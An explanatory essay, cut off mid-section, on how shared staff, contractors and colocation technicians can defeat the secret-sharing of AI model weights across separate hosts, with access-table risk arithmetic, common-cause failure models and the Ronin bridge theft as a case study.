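# Shared staff, contractors and buildings behind separate hosts of secret-shared model weights

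## How splitting model weights between hosts is meant to protect them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model behaves as its developer wants. To run the model, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer. Anyone who copies the file and knows the model's layout can run the model without repeating the training. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) classes the weights as valuable proprietary assets because training a large language model takes immense resources. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for an encrypted model file format, lists the dangers as model stealing, unauthorised access and illegal redistribution.

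A developer that rents servers has to put its model weights on somebody else's machines. The weights can stay encrypted on a disk or a network cable, but an ordinary processor can calculate only with readable numbers, so the weights sit unencrypted in memory during use. Cohere, an AI company that offers hosted models, says in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure provider in a conventional set-up "can read anything in host memory". In practice, this access belongs to people. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists where privileged access sits: the host machine, the hypervisor (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), storage, the network, the data centre and support.

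In secret sharing, the developer splits the weights into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different host, a separate company that runs servers, so no host ever holds a readable copy.

### Additive and threshold shares

Suppose one weight, written as a whole number, is 37, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so counting wraps round to 0 after 100. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 80, and sends it to host A. Host B gets 37 − 80 = −43, which is 58 modulo 101. Adding the two shares rebuilds the weight, because 80 + 58 = 138, which is 37 modulo 101.

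Host A learns nothing about the weight from its share of 80. If the weight were 0, host B's share would be 21; if it were 1, host B's share would be 22; and so on for all 101 possible weights, which all fit the 80 equally well. The same holds for host B and its 58. There is no key to guess, so unlimited computing power does not help either host. *PRISM* (Li, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which presents a system for querying several owners' databases, describes the same scheme with a smaller example (4 = 3 + 1 modulo 5) and for any number of servers. The shares add up to the secret, and a server needs all of them to know it. Real weights are fractions, so a system first scales and rounds them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) multiplies each number by a power of two, rounds to the nearest integer and then computes modulo another power of two.

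With additive sharing, losing one share makes the rest useless. Threshold sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, avoids this by hiding the secret in a polynomial. If the weight is again 37 and the random slope is 20, three hosts receive the values of 37 + 20x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 77 and 97. Two points fix a straight line, so any two hosts can together find its value at x = 0, which is the weight (the first two, for instance, get 2 × 57 − 77 = 37). A single share doesn't narrow down the weight, because one line passes through that point for each possible weight. The number of shares needed is called the threshold, and a polynomial of higher degree raises it. With a threshold of two among three hosts, the developer can lose one host and keep the model, but a thief also needs only two shares, from any pair of hosts.

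### Computing without rebuilding the weights

This is all that storage requires, but serving a model to users is harder. The developer could combine the shares on one machine for each session, but that machine would then hold the complete weights in memory, and the split would not protect them during use. The alternative is multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols in which the hosts compute on their shares and produce only shares of the result.

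Addition is easy because each host just adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder, and *SecureRouter* (2026) describes a way to do it. Suppose the hosts hold shares of a weight x, an input y, and a random triple a, b and c prepared in advance, where c = ab. They compute and exchange the masked differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b, which reveal nothing about x or y because a and b are random. The product is xy = c + εb + δa + εδ. Since both hosts now know ε and δ, each can compute its own share of the product without further communication. In the toy arithmetic, with x = 37, y = 5 and the triple 12, 90 and 70, the differences are 25 and 16, and the formula gives 2,912, which equals 37 × 5 = 84 modulo 101. The hosts use each triple once and then discard it. A model needs an enormous number of these steps, plus more elaborate protocols for comparisons and other non-linear operations.

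Traffic between hosts is slow. In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) explain that protocols based on secret sharing require a network round trip for every successive layer of multiplications, and that over long distances each trip can take from milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. They rewrote a standard MPC framework for a fast local network and made a matrix multiplication roughly ten times faster. They optimistically estimate that moving from a wide-area network to a fast local one, with all the software improvements they can foresee, could give a speed-up of up to a thousand times. A developer that wants usable speed therefore has a reason to put its hosts in neighbouring buildings or the same building, even though keeping them separate would favour placing them farther apart.

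### Whether anyone does this

No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) is publicly known to serve a model from secret shares across separate hosts, though one that did might well not disclose it. Much of the research aims to protect something other than the weights. Ma and Schmid's threat model treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise and protects the user's prompt, although their method also works when the weights are in shares. They tested it on BERT and GPT-style models. IBM Research names Signal, Coinbase, Google, Apple, Meta and J.P. Morgan among the companies that have adopted distributed trust, but they use it to protect users' data.

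The companies describe using hardware to protect weights. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor feature that isolates a program's memory even from the software that controls the machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such tools as a way to improve the security of its model weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind let two outside bodies evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves on Google's cloud without showing them the weights. Other commercial deployments depend on private-cloud inference or legal agreements, according to *CryptoTensors*. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, particularly through side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. This is the case for adding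 secret sharing. But secret-shared frontier weights have no track record, so evidence on how such a split might fail has to come from similar arrangements.

### The non-collusion assumption

Secret sharing guarantees that too few shares reveal nothing, but it cannot prevent someone from collecting enough of them. Every such system therefore rests on a non-collusion assumption. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026), which describes a protocol for running decision trees on two clouds, states this assumption using a number t, where any t servers together cannot rebuild the secret but t + 1 servers can. With two servers, t is 1, so a single share reveals nothing and both together reveal the whole secret. For a set of hosts, the assumption is then that no adversary ever obtains t + 1 shares, whichever hosts they come from and however long it takes to collect them.

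*Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) gave non-collusion a formal definition. The usual security definition in multi-party computation has a single adversary who controls all the corrupted parties and sees everything they see. The paper adds a set of independent adversaries, each of whom corrupts at most one party, has access only to what that party sees, and shares no state with the others. If these adversaries also follow the protocol, the only messages that pass between them are the ones it prescribes, and the protocol can stay private even when every party is corrupted. Under the usual definition, privacy would be impossible in that case because the single adversary would already know all the secrets.

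The published arguments that real hosts behave like this are mostly short, a paragraph or two in the section on threats, and they aren't backed by data.

The most explicit argument that the hosts won't collude is based on commercial rivalry. In *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the two servers belong to different cloud companies, and collusion means that one company reveals its shares to the other. Doing so gives the competitor evidence of a data leak, which it can use to have the first company penalised under data privacy law and take over its market share. Both companies face this risk, so neither will reveal its shares first. Li and colleagues appeal more briefly to economic interest, the illegality of collusion and jurisdictional boundaries. Liu and colleagues argue that, for a large cloud company, the reputational damage from any evidence of misbehaviour would likely outweigh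 the value of the stolen data.

That last comparison is weaker for frontier weights than for the bank and hospital records that Liu and colleagues had in mind, because the weights may be worth far more. The privacy statutes may not apply either. Weights are not personal data in any ordinary sense, so a developer would presumably have to rely on contract and trade secret law. Still, it is hard to imagine two large cloud companies deciding as companies to pool their shares of a customer's model, given their rivalry.

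Kamara and colleagues give a wider list of reasons why parties might not collude, including that collusion may be infeasible or too costly, or that physical means, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it. They add that if independent outside attackers compromise the parties, those attackers may lack the capacity or opportunity to compromise the same system. For example, malware spreading through a network might compromise one party while a dedicated attacker compromises another. Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P2RAG*, a system that searches private documents for a language model, cite this passage to support their two-server design and restate the point as attackers being unable to coordinate. The original setting was slightly different because it had one cloud server helping a group of clients, and the remark about weak incentives concerned that server colluding with a client,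 not two clouds colluding with each other.

Li and Zhang make a third kind of argument, that companies canneasily conspire if neither knows the other is involved. A model provider can put its model on two platforms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, without telling either about the other. This works in their system because the two servers never communicate. The argument also holds well for shares in storage, but it is weak for a language model run under the MPC described above, where the hosts exchange messages at every multiplication and each can see that it has a counterpart, and probably where. Li and Zhang also mention game-theoretic schemes that make collusion unprofitable.

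### A company that colludes and a person with two keys

In the arguments from rivalry, reputation and ignorance, the potential colluder is a company that weighs profit against penalties before deciding whether to pass its share to another company. But an insider, meaning any employee or contractor with authorised physical or administrative access, does not need a company's consent to pass on a share.

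A maintenance engineer with contracts at both host A and host B could copy A's share in March and B's in June, then add them together at home. The rivalry argument does not cover this case, because neither company has made a decision and A has disclosed nothing that B could use as evidence against it. If anyone found out, the reputational damage would fall on the two hosts rather than on her. She would face other deterrents, such as prosecution and the loss of her living, and these may be strong, but the papers do not discuss them.

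Keeping each cloud unaware that the other holds a share can even weaken the protection, because neither cloud can then notice that the same engineer works for both. Only the developer can notice this, and only if it knows who the engineers are. A single person with access to both hosts also doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, so the argument that attackers cannot coordinate applies only when there are at least two of them.

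In formal terms, the engineer is the single adversary of the older definition, who corrupts several parties and sees everything they see. Kamara and colleagues assume independent adversaries, which excludes her by definition. The theorems remain correct, but their premise is false wherever she works. The problem is that the assumption covers every adversary, but the reasons given for it apply mainly to boards of directors.

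The protocol would not detect someone copying a server's share of the weights. Most of these systems assume that the servers are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can, and a server still computes correctly after someone copies its share. Unlike most, Li and Zhang's system lets the client check each answer, which catches a server that tampers with results but not one whose share has been copied, because copying doesn't change the results.

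Some researchers consider individual staff as well as companies. Liu and colleagues reject designs that place both parties in one cloud data centre, because a malicious employee there could see both parties' memories and "subvert MPC entirely". Their own proposal uses neighbouring data centres, with disjoint sets of employees running the machines and guarding the buildings. They raise the objection against a single provider, but it applies equally to two providers that share an engineer. However, access to a server room does not necessarily give someone access to a share, since disk encryption, enclaves, cameras and escorts may prevent it, and jobs differ in how much they let a person read.

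One person can gain access to two or more hosts in several ways. A colocation operator, which rents space and power to tenants with their own servers, may house several hosts and send the same technicians to all of them. One operator may also run the buildings or the rented GPU capacity that several hosts sell under their own names. Maintenance firms and outside engineers serve competing companies, and staff move from one provider to another. Contractors administer systems that their owners, such as intelligence agencies, deliberately keep separate. The developer, as the dealer who splits the weights, employs people who can reach every share at once. A state that wants the weights can look for whichever of these people is easiest to recruit.

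## What one shared person does to the odds

A developer can check a split by making an access table, which lists everyone with access and marks the hosts whose shares each person could reach. Suppose the developer splits a model additively among hosts A, B and C, so a thief needs all three shares. In the table below, the technician works for a colocation operator that houses both A and B, the vendor engineer repairs equipment at B and C, and the deployment engineer works for the model's owner and loads the shares onto the hosts' servers.

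| Person | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation technician | yes | yes | no |
| Vendor engineer | no | yes | yes |
| Owner's deployment engineer | yes | yes | yes |
| Employee of A | yes | no | no |
| Employee of B | no | yes | no |
| Employee of C | no | no | yes |

Five groups can reach all three shares with no unnecessary members. The deployment engineer can do it alone. The technician can do it with either the vendor engineer or C's employee, and the vendor engineer can do it with A's employee. The fifth group is the three employees together.

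The smallest group that can steal the weights therefore has one member. If the owner removes the deployment engineer's access, the smallest group has two. Removing only the technician or only the vendor engineer after that doesn't help, because whichever one remains still needs just one accomplice, who in the vendor engineer's case would be at A. Once both have gone, a theft takes three people, which is presumably the protection the developer expected when it picked three hosts.

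With a two-of-three threshold, the arrangement in the table would be much less secure. The technician and the vendor engineer can each reach two shares, so either could meet the threshold alone, even after the deployment engineer had gone.

Finding the smallest group is a set-cover problem, in which the general task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the hosts, and each person corresponds to a set of hosts. Computer scientists have studied nearly the same question for software permissions. *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control* defines what a group of roles may do collectively as the union of what each role may do. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a policy under which no k − 1 users together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. The developer wants this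 policy to hold for three hosts with k = 3, but the deployment engineer's access alone violates it.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prove that checking such a policy is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. This hardly matters when there are only a few hosts. With three hosts, there are seven combinations a person could reach (A only, A and B, and so on), so a list of thousands of staff reduces to at most seven rows. The hard part is finding everyone who belongs in the table, and automated dependency audits are one tool for doing so.

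In an example from the same paper, Bob places an order, loses his permission to order goods, and then gains permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An engineer who leaves host A for host B is in the same position if she kept a copy of A's share. The table therefore has to cover every host a person could have reached since the developer last re-randomised the shares.

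### The odds for three hosts and for four

Suppose that 100 people can reach the share at each host, and that a hostile state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recruiting any given one of them in a year. This rate is illustrative. The state gets a host's share if it recruits at least one of the 100, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or just under 1 percent. If the three hosts have no staff in common and the recruitments are independent, the chance of losing all three shares in a year is 0.00995³, about 1 in a million.

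Now suppose the three hosts share one engineer, who is among the 100 people with access at each. The state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recruiting her, which would get it everything. It could still recruit three separate people instead, but that adds only about 1 in a million to the chance of theft. Sharing one engineer therefore makes the theft about a hundred times more likely, and she accounts for about 99 percent of the risk even though 298 people have access.

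If nobody worked at more than one host, adding a fourth host with its own share would cut the chance of losing everything from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100 million. If the engineer also works at the fourth host, the total chance falls by less than 1 percent, because the 1 in 10,000 chance of recruiting her is the same however many hosts she can reach. If she cannot reach the fourth host, the state would need to recruit her and somebody else, and the chance returns to about 1 in a million.

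The same calculation roughly shows which people in the access table add most to the risk, if each employee row stands for 100 people and the other three rows for one person each. With everyone in place, the chance of losing all three shares is about 1 in 10,000. Removing the deployment engineer cuts it by a factor of more than 30, to about 3 in a million. Also removing the technician and the vendor engineer cuts it by a further factor of three, to about 1 in a million.

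Often the overlap is a whole team. Ten people who can each reach all three hosts raise the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If the same 100 people staff all three hosts, the chance is 1 in 100, and the split gives no protection against them.

The shared engineer raises the odds of theft by a larger factor when the recruitment rate is lower. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability that three independent hosts are all compromised in the same year is nearly 1 in 1,000, and the shared engineer only about doubles it. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, that happens to independent hosts about once in a billion years, and she makes the theft 10,000 times more likely. Better vetting lowers the risk in both arrangements, but it also raises the fraction of the remaining risk that comes from anyone the hosts share.

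The figures also assume that a share stolen this year is useless next year, which is true only if the developer refreshes the shares annually. If the shares stay the same for five years, the chance that three hosts without common staff lose all of them in that time is about 1 in 8,600, compared with about 1 in 200,000 under annual refresh. Refreshing gives little protection against the shared engineer, who can copy all three shares between one refresh and the next.

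### Common-cause failure in reliability engineering

Machines can have the same problem, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, so a calculation that treated them as independent would have put the chance of losing all three close to zero.

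The simplest way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it for its risk analysts in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). If Q is the total probability that one component fails, the model divides it into an independent part and a common part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and in the model a shared cause always makes every component in the group fail. The probability that three components all fail is then approximately ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ.

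For the three hosts, Q is about 0.01. The shared engineer is one of the 100 people at each host, so β is also about 0.01. The first term is about 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 10,000, as before. Adding hosts raises the exponent in the first term but doesn't change the second, which is why the fourth host reduced the risk so little. The two terms would be equal only if β were about Q², or 1 in 10,000. A common cause behind a tiny share of the thefts at any one host can still account for nearly all of the cases in which every host fails.

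The beta-factor model has no place for the technician, who reaches two hosts out of three. This is a known weakness, and the NRC notes that plant operators have mostly replaced the model with richer ones, though it remains useful where data are scarce. The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors. Each αₖ is the fraction of past failure events that disabled exactly k components. For a system of three that works as long as at least one component does, the probability of failure is

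(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

An additively shared secret is a system of this kind, because it stays safe as long as one host keeps its share secret. The first term covers three separate recruits, one at each host. The second covers one person who reaches two hosts plus a recruit at the third, and the last covers one person who reaches all three. The factor of 3/2 assumes that each pair of hosts is equally likely to have a person in common, but in the access table nobody covers just A and C.

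Nuclear engineers can estimate these factors because plant operators have been reporting failures for decades. An NRC review found 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and only about 10 percent of them involved similar components in different reactor units. Until it has better estimates, the NRC tells analysts to multiply the common-cause factors between units by 0.1. This is some evidence that separation weakens common causes, although the data cover accidental equipment failures, and reactor units on one site usually have a single operator. If the same discount applied to hosts, the shared engineer would still contribute a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the independent risk.

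Using different equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps failed together because of their packing, a part they had in common. The industry's modelling standard lists maintenance among the factors that can link failures, along with design, environment and service conditions. Two hosts could buy different servers but have the same engineer repair them. There is no count of thefts from hosts to use in estimating an alpha or a beta, so a developer has to work them out from the access table, one person at a time.

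### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, went further, arguing that adding protectors can reduce protection. He was writing about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. His first reason is the common-mode error, a fault that disables every component at once. In his words, "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

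Sagan's example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft. An extra engine can keep the plane flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are explosions that destroy the other engines. If each engine failed on 1 flight in 100 (a made-up figure, far higher than the real rate), a single-engine plane would crash on 1 percent of flights, a twin-engine plane on about 0.8 percent, and a three-engine plane on about 1.2 percent. A guard who works for the attackers is the equivalent of the exploding engine.

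With additive sharing, adding a fourth host doesn't directly make the weights less safe, because a thief there still needs the other three shares. It can do so indirectly if the extra work leads the owner to hire more people who can reach every host. Hiring two more deployment engineers, for example, triples the largest risk in the table. With threshold sharing, a fourth host can increase the risk directly. If any two shares rebuild the model and the developer doesn't raise the threshold, the number of pairs a thief could use goes from three to six. At a yearly risk of 1 percent per host, the chance of theft rises from about 3 to about 6 in 10,000 a year, even with no shared staff.

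Sagan's second reason is "social shirking", in which people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. This seems plausible for hosts, because staff may know that their share is worthless without the others, and it is hard to stay vigilant when guarding random numbers. His third reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Sagan reads the 1986 Challenger disaster this way. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup O-ring seal, but the cold affected both seals. Others blame production pressure, or engineers who had gradually come to accept deviations from the rules. A developer would make a similar mistake by accepting weaker security at each host because the weights are in shares.

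Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but objected that nobody knew how large they were. Sagan's shirking model starts with a guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so the force becomes useless at six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, which made the force far more effective than in Sagan's model, and it never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force approached perfect effectiveness and stayed there. Bunn also argued that a larger force has enough people to require that two always be present, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters much less than one among five.

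That last point holds for hosts only if each traitor can reach just one share. The deployment engineer is more like a guard who stands at every post, with access to every share. But Bunn is right that Sagan's curves came from assumed numbers, and so did the ones above for four hosts.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms, and the results supported two of them. Infiltration made security rise and then fall as the site hired more guards, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal, though it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The reversal follows fairly directly from the assumptions. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan made the number of infiltrators depend on the size of the force and on how far the force had outgrown the site's ability to supervise it, and held that ability constant. So the simulation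 shows how a reversal could happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. The implication for hosts is to expand supervision along with access.

Ghaffarzadegan also summarises the other replies. Yellman thought Sagan overstated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. That objection doesn't apply to additive shares, since a single host that keeps its share safe protects the entire model. Bunn and Sagan later agreed that guards are part of the threat. Their guide for managers, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

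### Deliberate targeting and partial access

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the hosts have separate staff and recruitment at one host is unrelated to recruitment at the others. A state that wants the weights will not recruit that way. Once it has recruited someone at A, it has every reason to try B and C next, because A's share is useless without theirs. Bunn points out that safety engineers plan for random hazards and human error, while security has to work against intelligent people who may think of something the designers did not.

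Suppose no two hosts share an employee, but a state mounts a serious campaign against them in 2 percent of years, and each host has an even chance of losing its share during a campaign. Each host still loses its share in 1 percent of years, as before. But all three lose their shares in one-eighth of the campaigns, or about once in 400 years, which is 25 times as often as in the earlier model with the shared engineer.

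Shared staff still matter when the adversary is a determined state. Suppose each approach to a possible recruit has a 1 in 5 chance of success, and any refusal leads to a report that ends the campaign. The state then succeeds 20 percent of the time if it needs one person, 4 percent if it needs two, and 0.8 percent if it needs three. These numbers are made up too, but the ranking doesn't depend on them. Against a deliberate adversary, the size of the smallest group in the access table is probably a better guide than any annual probability, because it counts the people the adversary must win over. A state would also look first for whoever has the widest access, so giving the shared engineer the same recruitment rate as everyone else probably understates the risk of the arrangement.

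The table also simplifies access to a yes or no, but not everyone with access to a host can read what is on its servers. A developer could replace each "yes" with an estimate of how likely that person is to get a usable share.

If everyone, including the shared engineer, had a 1 in 10 chance of getting the share out of each host they can access, independent of the other hosts, her contribution to the risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The risk from three separate recruits would fall to about 1 in a billion, so hers would still be a hundred times greater. If the 1 in 10 limit applied only to her and the hosts' own employees had full access, she would add just a tenth to the risk from three separate recruits. But her chances at different hosts may not be independent. If all three hosts use the same kind of equipment, someone who can get a share out of one can probably get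 it out of the others, and her contribution would then be 1 in 100,000.

### The Ronin bridge theft

A threshold failed through common access in March 2022, when a thief stole cryptocurrency from the bridge of Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. The bridge held funds that users had moved from the Ethereum blockchain. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, servers that each hold a signing key. Fortune (2022) said the rule was meant to ensure that nobody could move funds maliciously. The thief obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

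Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to its account of the theft, Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker compromised one employee and used that person's access to enter the company's systems and reach its four validators. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, the game's community organisation. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and it still worked in March.

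The bridge was designed so that an attacker would need keys from five separate validators. Because Sky Mavis held four of the keys, breaching two organisations was enough. The leftover permission reduced that to one, which the attacker entered through a single employee. If each of the nine keys had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing five or more would be about 1 in 80 million. With five keys within reach of one company's systems, the chance was that of somebody breaking into the company. An access table with one column per key would have shown the first overlap at a glance. It would have shown the second only if whoever compiled it had included permissions that everyone believed had lapsed.

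The comparison with model weights isn't exact. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, so an outsider took over an employee's access rather than recruiting a willing insider. The keys also authorised payments and were not pieces of a secret file. But the threshold failed as the model predicts, because one route reached enough keys.

Sky Mavis responded by increasing the number of validators to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Whether this helps depends on who runs them and how many signatures a withdrawal requires. Similarly, adding a fourth host helps little if the shared engineer works there too. Sky Mavis also had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the company learned of the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. A host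 would get no such complaint if someone copied its share of the model weights.

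## Colocation operators and technicians with physical access

Each tenant of a colocation operator locks its servers in a cabinet or, if it rents enough space, in a fenced-off cage. When a disk fails, the tenant's nearest employee may be in another country, so operators also sell their own technicians' labour, usually as "remote hands". The technician who could reach hosts A and B in the access table does this work. Whether those two entries should be "yes" depends on details such as who can order a repair and where the keys are kept.

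### A repair from ticket to closed cage

Suppose a disk fails in host A's server, which is in a building belonging to Equinix, a large international operator whose technician service is called Smart Hands. According to Equinix's *Smart Hands vs. Custom Orders*, the customer's authorised ordering contact should order and approve every job. That person fills in a form on the customer portal, which asks for the type of job, the building and cage, the time, a technical contact and somebody to notify, according to Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order*. The customer can also ask for a phone call before and after the work, text messages with the technician and, at some buildings, a video call. These are all optional, so an entire job can be done with nobody at host A watching.

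Cologix, a North American operator, also takes orders by phone. According to its customer guide (Cologix, 2023), staff who answer must call back on a number already on file, and the company no longer accepts remote-hands requests by email.

In *Other operational changes* (2026), Equinix told customers that from 13 October its staff would not ask permission before entering a cage or cabinet to carry out service orders, including Smart Hands jobs. They also would not ask before routine maintenance, such as testing the fire system or changing a light. A customer that wants to be asked first has to register a restriction on its space. Otherwise, people whose work does not involve the servers may also enter the cage. Some of them may not be Equinix employees, since Equinix uses outside vendors to help manage the physical infrastructure of its buildings.

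Equinix assigns only one technician to most jobs, according to its *Smart Hands FAQs*. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists disk drives and memory among the parts that technicians install, replace and remove. Technicians also restart, move and photograph servers. Equinix's *Order Types* includes a remote console service, in which the technician uses an Equinix laptop to give the customer live access to its own machine. Cologix technicians may connect a monitor and keyboard to a server, or type commands at an installed console. They may not attach a Cologix device to the customer's network or plug a USB stick into a Cologix device, so they can't use a USB stick in this way to carry files away.

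In its contract terms for American state and local governments, Equinix describes Smart Hands as visual and physical support without access to customer data. This is accurate in that the technician has no account on the server, but a technician who replaces a disk is holding the customer's data.

When the job is done, the technician records the time spent on each task, because Equinix bills in half-hour steps. Before equipment leaves the building, the customer files a shipment ticket and a guard checks it at the exit. This check should work for a server but is presumably weaker for a single drive, which fits in a pocket. If a patrol later finds the cabinet open, Equinix staff secure it and tell the customer through its account manager.

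The customer can order a log of who entered its cage and when, and a separate list of active access cards. Neither would show what the technician did inside. A camera might, but according to Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, the standard one films the cage door from inside, and a customer has to custom-order cameras that cover the rows or a particular cabinet.

These records also have a gap that matters specifically for split weights, because Equinix requires a separate order for each cage's entry log. If one technician works in A's cage and then in B's, the visits appear in two customers' records, and neither host has any reason to see the other's. The operator could spot the overlap, but it may not know that the two cages hold shares of the same secret. The developer does know, so it could require both hosts to order their entry logs and hand them over, then look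 for names that appear in both. This check would be cheap, but it would catch only technicians who had entered both cages and would miss colleagues who could be sent there later.

### Access lists, keys and the two-person rule

The tenant keeps the list of its own people who may enter. At Equinix, the tenant's administrators manage it in the portal. According to Equinix's *IBX Access Permissions* (IBX is the company's name for its data centres), an administrator can admit a person to a whole building or to particular cages, for a fixed period or indefinitely, and can add the right to bring guests or remove equipment. Full permission for a building also covers any cages the tenant later rents there.

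The operator can't be expected to know that an engineer has left host A. Equinix deactivates a person's physical access after 365 days without a visit, which is a long time for a former employee's badge to keep working. Cologix may cancel badges after twelve months without use, and it disclaims liability if a former employee gets in because the customer never asked it to deactivate the badge. The Ronin bridge had the same kind of weakness, a permission left in place after it was no longer needed.

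Contractors are harder to spot in these lists. Cologix issues badges for a customer's vendors under the customer's company name, so an outside engineer who repairs servers for both A and B in one building would presumably be listed once under A and once under B. Anyone comparing the lists by employer would miss the connection.

The tenant doesn't choose the operator's own staff. Equinix's contract lets it pass work to independent contractors, although it stays responsible for what they do. The contract caps Equinix's liability for a Smart Hands job at the fee for that job. Claims under fraud statutes are exempt, so the cap might not apply if a technician stole something, but it would apply to an ordinary mistake that exposed a share. The claim would belong to the host, since the model's developer has no contract with the operator.

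Tenants can make entry harder, but they generally can't keep the operator out. Cologix supplies two sets of keys and offers to store them on site. At Equinix, a tenant that adds its own card reader must give Equinix two cards. A tenant can also replace all of Equinix's access devices with its own system, but Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency. In rooms where several tenants rent single cabinets, tenants can choose only a combination lock or a card-and-PIN reader under Equinix's control.

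Equinix also sells a two-person rule, which requires two people with access to present their credentials before the cage opens. It is available only as a custom order and requires a restriction on the space. How much it helps depends on who the two people are. If any two technicians can open the cage, and the same team serves A and B, two technicians working together could reach both shares. If one of the two must be the host's own employee, a technician who serves both hosts would need an accomplice at each, so the theft would take three people. That is one more than if the hosts had no technician in common and no such rule.

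These documents show that, under the standard arrangements, one of the operator's employees can be alone with a customer's open server as part of a normal working day. They are the operators' own descriptions of how the service is supposed to work, and practice at a given building may be stricter or looser. None of them is evidence that technicians steal from customers.

### What a technician could take from the server

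How much a technician can take during a visit depends on where the share is at the time. A share on an unencrypted disk is the easiest to take, because anyone who has the disk can read it. The share's size gives some protection against copying. Liu and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their test of computing on shares, which would make a share of a trillion-weight model 8 terabytes. Copying that much over a one-gigabit connection would take nearly 18 hours, far longer than a half-hour job. But the share would fit on one large drive, and technicians routinely replace drives.

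An encrypted disk is useless to a technician without the key. Encryption matters against a technician who can reach both A and B, because the disk keys may be the only remaining obstacle. It adds nothing against someone who can reach only A, whose share is useless alone. If the key is on the same server, in a form the server can use without outside help, a technician may be able to take it along with the share. A key that another system releases only to a running server is much safer.

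While a host is using its share, the share sits in ordinary memory in readable form, where disk encryption doesn't protect it. A technician who plugged in a keyboard would still face a login prompt, and a stolen memory module is far less useful than a stolen disk because memory usually loses its contents soon after it loses power. Added hardware is a more serious danger. Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious colocation operator could install a device inside a customer's server to monitor the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between the processor and its memory. This takes skill and preparation, so a bored technician is much less likely to do it than one backed by a foreign intelligence service.

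Protected memory is meant to deal with this. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it on return, so a device on the wiring should see only encrypted data. The protection depends on the chip's design never exposing its keys. But one of the enclave attacks that Liu and colleagues cite, by Lee and colleagues in 2020, went through the memory bus. That doesn't mean any technician could do the same, but it would be more honest for a developer to enter a low probability in the access table than to write "no" just because the host uses enclaves.

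### Stolen logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

An outsider who can send an honest technician on a false errand might not need a dishonest one. Whether this was possible was publicly disputed in February 2023, after Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained customers' logins for the support websites of two large Asian operators, GDS Holdings of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore.

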